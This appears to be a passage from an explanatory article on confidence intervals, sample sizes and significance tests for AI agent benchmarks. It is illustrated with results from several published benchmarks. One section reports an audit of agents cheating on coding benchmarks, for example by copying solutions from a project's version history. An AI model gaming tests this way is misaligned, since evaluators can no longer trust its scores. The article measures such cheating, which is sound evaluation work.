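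The Wilson interval also has poor coverage when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%. With 100 tasks and a true rate just under 0.18%, its coverage falls to about 84%. This is because the agent succeeds at least once about 16% of the time, and even one success puts the lower limit above the true rate.

### Three other intervals

To calculate the 95% **Agresti–Coull interval**, you add two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the results, then use the Wald formula. For FeasiGen's labels, this gives 270 of 287 and an interval of 91.3% to 96.8%. The interval is easy to calculate by hand but tends to be wider than necessary. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that it is on average the widest of the alternatives they compared. It can also include impossible rates, such as −4.8% for the agent that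 rejected none of six tasks.

The **Clopper–Pearson interval** uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. It excludes a true rate only if, at that rate, a score at least as high as the observed one, or one at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. This guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, but actual coverage is often well above 95%, so the interval is wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". In a comment published with their 2001 paper, Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta reply that too much coverage is better than too little. They recommend less conservative methods that still guarantee 95% coverage. With 25 observations, the intervals from these methods were at most 2.5 points wider than the shortest of the approximate ones.

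A **Bayesian interval** starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each true rate is before the test. If every rate is equally plausible and the agent passes s of n tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and its middle 95% is the interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside the interval. Many people mistakenly read ordinary confidence intervals this way. But someone has to choose the prior, and with few tasks the choice affects the result. Brown and colleagues prefer the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%.

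Here are the 95% intervals for three results, using equal plausibility as the Bayesian prior. The middle column is for an agent that rejects exactly half of GeoBenchX's 98 unsolvable tasks:

| Method | 0 of 6 | 49 of 98 | 268 of 283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 40.1% to 59.9% | 92.1% to 97.3% |
| Wilson | 0% to 39.0% | 40.3% to 59.7% | 91.4% to 96.8% |
| Agresti–Coull | −4.8% to 44.8% | 40.3% to 59.7% | 91.3% to 96.8% |
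| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 45.9% | 39.7% to 60.3% | 91.4% to 97.0% |
| Bayesian | 0.4% to 41.0% | 40.3% to 59.7% | 91.4% to 96.7% |

In the middle column, the choice of method changes each limit by at most 0.6 points. It matters far more with six tasks.

### The rule of three

By the rule of three, an agent that makes no mistakes on n tasks probably has a true error rate below 3/n. An agent with error rate e gets through n independent tasks without a mistake with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is at least about 30. For smaller samples, the exact expression is better. With six tasks, it gives 39%, while the rule of three gives 50%.

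A perfect score on GeoBenchX's 98 unsolvable tasks would therefore be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes on EarthRecord's 12 unanswerable questions, so the exact upper bound on its error rate for such questions is 22%.

The rule gives a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, so the corresponding exact limit is about 3.7/n.

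### Normal approximations and small benchmarks

Few benchmark papers reported any uncertainty when Miller argued for error bars in 2024. For scores of 0 or 1, the standard error he recommended is the one used in the Wald interval. The interval follows from the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) agree that evaluations need error bars but object to calculating them with the central limit theorem (CLT). They argue that this method works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for the smaller, specialized ones that are becoming more common, such as MLE-Bench, which has 75 machine learning competitions.

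To test this, they simulated evaluations with known success rates. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated the experiment five times. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their stated level, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to it even with very few questions.

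Bowyer and colleagues also calculated intervals for real results on a LangChain test in which agents spell out strings by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. With only 20 questions, some of the Wald intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

The 92.5% figure is an average over all true rates, including those near 0% and 100%, where the Wald interval is least accurate, so the problem is somewhat smaller for a benchmark on which agents score between 30% and 70%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but they deliberately avoid naming a cutoff because it is hard to know in advance how many questions are enough. The alternatives are just as easy to use. The Python library SciPy, for example, calculates a Wilson interval in a line or two of code. That seems a good enough reason to stop reporting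 Wald intervals, even where they do little harm.

### Recent benchmarks that use Wilson intervals

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited successful runs on five agent benchmarks to see how often agents had cheated, for instance by copying the solution from a project's version history. They chose Wilson intervals because their samples were fairly small and many of the rates were close to zero. They note that the Wald interval, among other faults, collapses to a single point when the count is zero, "implying certainty simply because no events were observed".

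Their results include several such zeros. They confirmed no cheating by GPT-6 Astra on the 96 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in their comparison, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 3.85%. They also found none on 41 tasks from another coding benchmark, where the interval is 0% to 8.57%, and none by Claude Opus 4.8 on 295 MCP-Atlas tasks, where it is 0% to 1.29%. The Wald interval would be 0% to 0% in all three cases, although 295 tasks give much stronger evidence of a low cheating rate than 41 do.

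*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) also reports Wilson intervals, but for a larger test with rates further from 0% and 100%. The benchmark has 750 tasks in which an agent must call a tool and then use what it returns, even when the result contradicts what the model probably remembers. Grok-4.3 had the highest success rate, 86.3%, with a Wilson interval of 83.7% to 88.6%. The Wald interval would be 83.9% to 88.8%, so the choice of method makes almost no difference here. Soni treats the top three models as a leading cluster because their intervals overlap.

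### Planning with Wald, reporting with Wilson

The Wald formula is adequate for planning when the expected rate is between about 20% and 80%, because the designer is guessing the rate and an error in that guess matters more than the difference between the methods. For reporting results, the Wilson interval is the better default whatever the rate. Brown and colleagues recommend the Agresti–Coull interval for samples above 40 because it is simpler to present, but Alan Agresti and Brent Coull prefer Wilson's interval for statistical practice and their own for teaching. None of these intervals corrects for near-copies of tasks or for counting repeated runs as separate tasks.

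The Wald formula can give too few tasks when the expected rate is high. If a designer expects an agent to reject 95% of unsolvable tasks and wants a 5-point margin at 95% confidence, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² = 73 tasks, compared with 385 at an expected rate of 50%. But if the agent then rejects 69 of the 73, or 94.5%, the Wilson interval is 86.7% to 97.8%, and its lower end is almost 8 points below the observed rate instead of the planned 5.

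A designer who cares about the lower end can plan for it directly. The Wilson method calculates the standard error at the limit itself, so you put the desired lower limit into the variance part of the Wald formula in place of the expected rate. To show that an agent scoring 95% has a true rate of at least 90%, you need 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or 139 tasks. The table compares the Wald formula with two ways of planning for a Wilson interval, assuming that the observed rate matches the expected one:

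| Expected rate | Wald margin of 5 points | Wilson interval 10 points wide | Wilson lower limit 5 points below the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 381 | 381 |
| 80% | 246 | 245 | 289 |
| 90% | 139 | 141 | 196 |
| 95% | 73 | 83 | 139 |
| 99% | 16 | 43 | 87 |

The Wald formula stops making sense in the last row. An agent can't score 99% on 16 tasks, because a single mistake lowers its score to 94%.

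A 5-point margin is also less useful at high rates. If an agent rejects 95% of unsolvable tasks, a 5-point margin means it might fail on anywhere from almost none of them to one in ten. A 2-point margin would be more informative, but it requires 457 tasks by the Wald formula.

The smaller numbers also depend on a correct guess of the rejection rate. If the designer writes 73 tasks and the agent rejects only half of them, the margin is about 11 points instead of 5. Planning for a rate of 50%, which requires 385 tasks, avoids this risk. If the agent then rejects 366 of them, or 95%, the Wilson interval is 92.4% to 96.8%.

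## Sample sizes for subgroups, matched pairs and comparisons between agents

The 385 tasks that give a 5-point margin at 95% confidence are enough for only one rate, so separate solve and rejection rates for each complexity group multiply the number. At the 90% confidence level that Krechetova and Kochedykov chose, with p = 0.5, parts of GeoBenchX have much wider margins than the whole:

| Part of GeoBenchX | Tasks | Margin of error |
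|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 202 | ±5.8 points |
| Solvable tasks | 104 | ±8.1 points |
| Unsolvable tasks | 98 | ±8.3 points |
| Spatial operations group | 53 | ±11.3 points |
| Merge-visualize group | 36 | ±13.7 points |
| Solvable heatmap and contour tasks | 13 | ±22.8 points |
| Unsolvable merge-visualize tasks | 6 | ±33.6 points |

Even the more reliable Wilson interval runs from 22% to 78% for an agent that rejects three of those six tasks.

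The margin of error for a difference between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so it is larger than either group's own margin. Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched 72% of the tasks in the easiest group and 60% in the next, but the margin for that 12-point difference is about 18 points, so the decline could be due to chance. Gemini 2.0's fall from 68% in the easiest group to 32% in the hardest is too large to be due to chance.

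### Combining groups of fixed size

A fixed number of tasks in each group can make the overall rate more precise. Suppose group h has n_h tasks, a success rate of p_h and a weight of W_h, and the weights add up to 1. Then:

overall rate = Σ W_h p_h

variance of the overall rate = Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

This stratified formula generalizes the earlier calculation, which used o3-mini's rejection rate of 76% and solve rate of 21% to narrow its pooled margin from 5.8 to 4.8 points. Stratifying does not narrow the margins for the separate solve and rejection rates, because they still depend on 104 and 98 tasks.

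Anyone who knows roughly how often users ask for impossible things can weight the scores on solvable and unsolvable tasks to match, and so get a more relevant ranking from the same results. With GeoBenchX's near-even mix, o3-mini leads Claude Sonnet 3.7 by 48% to 33%. If 10% of requests to a mapping assistant were impossible, Claude Sonnet 3.7 would lead by 46.4% (±7.3 points) to 26.5% (±6.0 points), with both margins at 90% confidence.

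### Variants of the same task

All these margins assume independent tasks, but an agent that gets one variant of a seed task right will probably get the others right too. If each seed produces m tasks, and the outcomes of two tasks from the same seed have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the success rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tasks. With 50 seeds, four tasks per seed and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1.9. The 200 tasks are equivalent to about 105 independent ones, and the margin at 95% confidence is 9.6 points instead of 6.9. Writing four more variants of each seed would double the work but raise the equivalent number only to 129, and no number of additional variants could raise it above 167.

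Miller measured how related questions affect the standard error, using Anthropic's models on existing tests. MGSM has 250 math problems in ten languages, and treating the translations as related raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The 2,500 questions therefore gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. On DROP, where many questions share a passage of text, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

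After testing, you can correct for this without estimating ρ, because Miller's clustered standard error is calculated directly from the scores. For each seed, you subtract the overall average from each task's score and add up the differences. You then square each seed's total, add the squares, divide by the square of the number of tasks and take the square root. If variants of a seed tend to succeed or fail together, their differences add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows.

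Many evaluations seem to skip such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. The true margins would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as reported.

Related tasks are especially common in benchmarks such as FAIL-TaLMs, where Treviño and colleagues altered solvable tasks to make the others.

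#### Matched pairs

An agent's results on the two tasks in a matched pair can be negatively correlated. An agent that rejects everything gets exactly one task right in every pair, so its pooled match rate is 50% on any set of pairs, with no sampling error. A milder tendency to reject tasks also reduces sampling error, but by less.

In AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues found a negative correlation within pairs for 15 of 17 models. The average correlation of −0.10 gives a design effect of 0.9, so the 526 tasks estimate the average of the two rates as precisely as 584 independent tasks would. On HERA, though, GPT-5.6 Luna's correlation was about +0.27, so the 120 tasks are equivalent to only about 94 independent ones. It is safer to treat each pair as a cluster and calculate the standard error from the results than to assume the correlation is positive or negative.

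For paired accuracy, n is the number of pairs. AgentAbstain's 263 pairs give a margin of up to 6.0 points at 95% confidence. Each of its eight scenarios has only 30 to 39 pairs, so the margin for a single scenario can reach 16 to 18 points. A 5-point margin requires 385 pairs, or 770 tasks.

### New tasks or repeated runs

A formula from Miller shows how much repeated runs can narrow the margin. Let x be the agent's chance of passing a particular task, which varies from task to task. If the agent runs each of n tasks K times, the variance of its average score is:

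[variance of x between tasks + (average of x(1 − x))/K] / n

Repeated runs shrink only the second term, while new tasks shrink both. In Miller's example, the agent's chances of passing are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the average run-to-run variance is 1/6. For a benchmark that starts with 98 unsolvable tasks, the margins at 95% confidence would be:

| Total runs | Repeating the same 98 tasks | A new task for every run |
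|---|---|---|
| 98 | ±9.9 points | ±9.9 points |
| 196 | ±8.1 points | ±7.0 points |
| 392 | ±7.0 points | ±4.9 points |
| 980 | ±6.3 points | ±3.1 points |

Even with unlimited repeats, the margin would not fall below 5.7 points. Adding repeats can still be better than adding tasks, because a run may cost cents while a new task takes an expert hours to build.

How much repeated runs help depends on the agent. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that control a simulated robot arm in tasks with a hidden obstacle. In one experiment, they restarted each agent twice from the same failed attempt, with the same feedback. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same outcome both times in 54 of 60 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 52 of 72. Half the rate of disagreement estimates the run-to-run variance, which is about a quarter of the total variance for Opus and more than half for Sonnet. Unlimited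 repeats would therefore narrow the margin of error by about 12% for Opus and 34% for Sonnet.

Setting the temperature to zero, as Krechetova and Kochedykov did where possible, makes runs more alike but doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test with one-word answers. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more likely answer, so a 60% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes 0%. If the chances were spread evenly from 0 to 100% before, the variance between tasks triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run at the normal temperature has the same total variance, but repeating runs reduces it at that temperature and not at zero.

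### What every task has in common

Adding tasks or repeating runs does not reveal the effect of anything that stays the same throughout the benchmark. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, showed this by asking GPT-4 to count how often a word appears in a list. They generated 500 random lists for each version of the task. With 20-item lists of the words "mango" and "peach", GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when the list came first. When they kept the original wording but changed the listed words to "airedale" and "aspidistra", accuracy fell to 29.6%.

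The usual margin of error for 500 trials at 48.2% is 4.4 points, far too small to explain either change. It covers only the random choice of lists, because the wording and the words stayed fixed within each version. Ball and colleagues therefore conclude that it is only a lower bound. They call generalizing beyond those fixed choices the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", a term from a 1973 paper by the psychologist Herbert Clark. In Clark's example, one experimenter finds that people handle nouns better than verbs and another finds the opposite. Both results are statistically significant, but each experimenter tested many people on a single small selection of words.

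GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such changes, but the statistical problem is the same. In a benchmark like GeoBenchX, the wording of the requests varies from task to task, so the margin of error at least partly reflects its effect. But the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the program around the model are the same in all 202 tasks. If a different sentence about when to call `reject_task` would change the rejection rate by 20 points, adding a thousand tasks would not reveal it. A designer can measure such effects by running a sample of tasks under several equally reasonable prompts and reporting the spread, or can limit the claim to the exact prompt tested.

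### Comparing two agents

When two agents attempt the same tasks, McNemar's test compares them using only the tasks that one passes and the other fails, because the remaining tasks don't show which agent is better. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that passed. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one.

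Xie and colleagues used this test to compare two programs for guiding the same model through LEAF. One solved 108 of the 120 task instances within three attempts and the other solved 101. The first program solved eight instances that the second did not, and the second solved one that the first did not. The probability that nine tosses of a fair coin split 8–1 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 20/512, so the p-value is 0.039.

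But LEAF has only 40 tasks, with three instances of each, and Xie and colleagues point out that this calculation ignores the dependence among instances of the same task. If the eight wins came from five tasks and the one loss from a sixth, counting by task would give five wins and one loss, with a p-value of 0.22.

To compare models, they used a permutation test that keeps each task's three instances together. The test repeatedly swaps two models' results on randomly chosen whole tasks and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. Opus 5.5's first-attempt success rate of 47.5% was significantly higher than Sonnet 5.5's 26.7% (p = 0.001), but the difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at 50.0%, was not statistically significant.

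#### How many tasks a comparison needs

The number of tasks depends on the difference δ that the designer wants to detect and on d, the share of tasks on which the agents disagree. For McNemar's test it is approximately:

n = (1.96√d + 0.842√(d − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.842 to 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. Detecting a 5-point difference between agents that disagree on 20% of the tasks takes 626 tasks, all run by both agents. If each agent instead ran a separate set of tasks, with success rates near 50%, each set would need about 1,560 tasks.

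| Share of tasks with disagreement | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 312 tasks | 77 tasks |
| 20% | 626 tasks | 155 tasks |
| 30% | 940 tasks | 234 tasks |

Two versions of the same model will often disagree on few tasks, so small differences between them are easier to detect.

GeoBenchX's 104 solvable tasks can reliably reveal a difference of about 12 points if two agents disagree on 20% of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 53% and GPT-4o solved 44%. If Sonnet alone solved 15 tasks and GPT-4o alone solved 6, the p-value would be 0.08, and more disagreement at the same gap would raise it. Sonnet's lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better at solving tasks. On AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues' 95% interval for the difference in paired accuracy between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 was −7.2 to +5.5 points. Their McNemar test gave a p-value of 1.00,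 but the interval shows that, with 263 pairs, either model could still have a real advantage of 5 points.

Repeated runs also help comparisons, because they remove some of the disagreement due to luck. Miller calculates that going from one run to ten per question reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points on a test with 198 questions, about the size of GeoBenchX. A small error makes both figures too high. At the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes between the two models, the variance of the difference between their chances of success is 1/12, not 1/9, so the correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. For the same reason, detecting a 3-point difference without run-to-run noise takes 727 questions, not the 969 that Miller estimates.

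Comparing more agents also raises the chance of finding a false difference. GeoBenchX's seven models form 21 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about one false difference on average even if all seven were equally good. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest of the 21 p-values to be below 0.05/21, the next below 0.05/20 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies it to all pairs, so users cannot correct only for the comparisons they choose to report. At the strictest threshold, 0.05/21, detecting a 5-point difference between two agents whose results differ on 20% of tasks takes about 1,200 tasks instead of 626.

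### Running only part of a benchmark

These formulas give the number of tasks needed to draw conclusions about all similar tasks. But a team with a large benchmark and a small budget may only want to know which of two agents would score higher on the whole benchmark. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) studied this by replaying public results as if the tasks had arrived one at a time.

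The results came from SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair software; AppWorld, in which they operate everyday apps through code; and a selection of tasks from τ-bench. Huang compared every pair of agents in each of these four sets, from 276 pairs on SWE-bench Lite down to 6 on τ-bench. For each pair, Huang shuffled the tasks at least 500 times and checked what an evaluator would have concluded after seeing 5% of them, 10% and so on up to 95%.

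The evaluator in this replay can declare that an agent is ahead by more than a chosen threshold, declare that it is not, or leave the comparison unresolved. It draws a conclusion only if at least 95% of bootstrap resamples agree with it. The tasks seen so far must also represent every group, such as each software project in SWE-bench, roughly in proportion to its size. Huang counts a share of the tasks as sufficient if three conditions hold:

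- Conclusions contradict the full benchmark in at most 5% of cases, in each direction.
- The evaluator concludes before covering all the groups in at most 5% of cases.
- At most 25% of comparisons remain unresolved.

The smallest sufficient shares varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Any lead | Lead above 5 points | Lead above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
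| τ-bench | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 496 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | None up to 95% | 55% | 35% |

On AppWorld, 88 tasks were enough to predict which agent would finish ahead. On both SWE-bench sets, a quarter of the tasks was enough to keep errors and coverage failures within the limits, but mainly because the evaluator left so many comparisons unresolved (56% on Lite and 94% on Verified).

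The coverage rule is a likelier reason for the contrast between AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified than closer scores, since about 70% of the pairs finished more than 10 points apart on both. Huang links the late result on Verified to how the tasks are spread over software projects. Allowing one task fewer per project made 75% of SWE-bench Lite enough to detect any lead.

The bootstrap also leaves comparisons unresolved for too long near the end of a benchmark, because it doesn't account for how few tasks are left. Suppose that after 285 of Lite's 300 tasks, the first agent has solved 60 that the second has not, and the second has solved 44 that the first has not. The first agent leads by 16, so the last 15 tasks cannot change the winner, but the comparison would stay unresolved because about 6% of the resamples would show no lead for the first agent. Some of the high percentages therefore reflect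 Huang's rules more than the benchmarks. Replacing the bootstrap with an exact McNemar test did not help, and raised the share of tasks needed to detect any lead to 25% on AppWorld, 35% on τ-bench and 95% on SWE-bench Verified.

Choosing tasks by cost failed on τ-bench. Running the cheapest quarter of the tasks used 11.5% of the full cost, but those tasks never covered all the subject areas properly. When Huang forced a conclusion from them anyway, the conclusion missed the lead in four of the five comparisons where one agent finished more than 5 points ahead. The risk would be greater in a benchmark with unsolvable tasks, since agents that reject a task usually stop early. Many of the cheapest tasks would be ones the agent had rejected, and few would involve the long attempts that show whether it can finish a job.

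Huang states that the results describe these completed benchmarks and do not predict performance on future tasks. The τ-bench results come from only four agents, so they are best read as an illustration. For a benchmark with solvable and unsolvable tasks, the lesson is to draw any partial sample from every combination of complexity group and solvability, and to allow "unresolved" as an answer.

### A worked design

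Suppose a designer wants four complexity groups, with a solve rate and a rejection rate for each, and a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence for all eight rates. The basic formula gives 97 tasks per rate, so the benchmark needs 8 × 97 = 776 tasks. They can be 388 matched pairs, with 97 in each group. If the designer can afford only 200 tasks, each of the eight rates depends on 25. With p = 0.5 and independent tasks, the margins for the two sizes are:

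| What the score covers | With 776 tasks | With 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of task in one group | ±10 points (97 tasks) | ±19.6 points (25 tasks) |
| Both kinds in one group | ±7.0 points (194 tasks) | ±13.9 points (50 tasks) |
| One kind across all groups | ±5.0 points (388 tasks) | ±9.8 points (100 tasks) |
| All tasks | ±3.5 points (776 tasks) | ±6.9 points (200 tasks) |

The designer may need more than 776 tasks. If the tasks for each rate are built two to a seed, with a correlation of 0.3 between the two, the design effect of 1.3 raises the total to 1,000. The margins also apply to one rate at a time, so with eight independent 95% intervals there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one misses its true rate. To be 95% confident in all eight at once, the designer would need about 187 tasks for each rate, or 1,496 in total.

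A comparison between agents can detect a difference of about 6 points in the solve rate or rejection rate with 388 tasks of one kind, if the agents disagree on 20% of them. Within one group, which has 97 tasks of each kind, it can detect a difference of about 13 points.

With 200 tasks, the designer can still report the overall solve and rejection rates to within about 10 points and detect differences of about 12 points between agents. This is enough to distinguish an agent that rejects 76% of impossible requests from one that rejects 14%, but not to rank agents a few points apart. The rates for the eight groups, with 25 tasks each, are too uncertain to support many conclusions. If two agents differ on 20% of a group's tasks, or five tasks, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.06 even when the same agent succeeds on all five. Repeated runs wouldn't make the group rates precise enough, because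 in Miller's example even unlimited repeats would leave a margin of about 11 points.

Spreading the 200 tasks evenly over the four groups still makes sense, because the overall rates then cover the full range of complexity. If the main purpose is to learn how complexity affects agents, two groups would be better than four. Each solve or rejection rate would then come from 50 tasks and have a margin of error of 13.9 points, so a 20-point drop from the easy group to the hard group would just exceed the 19.6-point margin for the difference.
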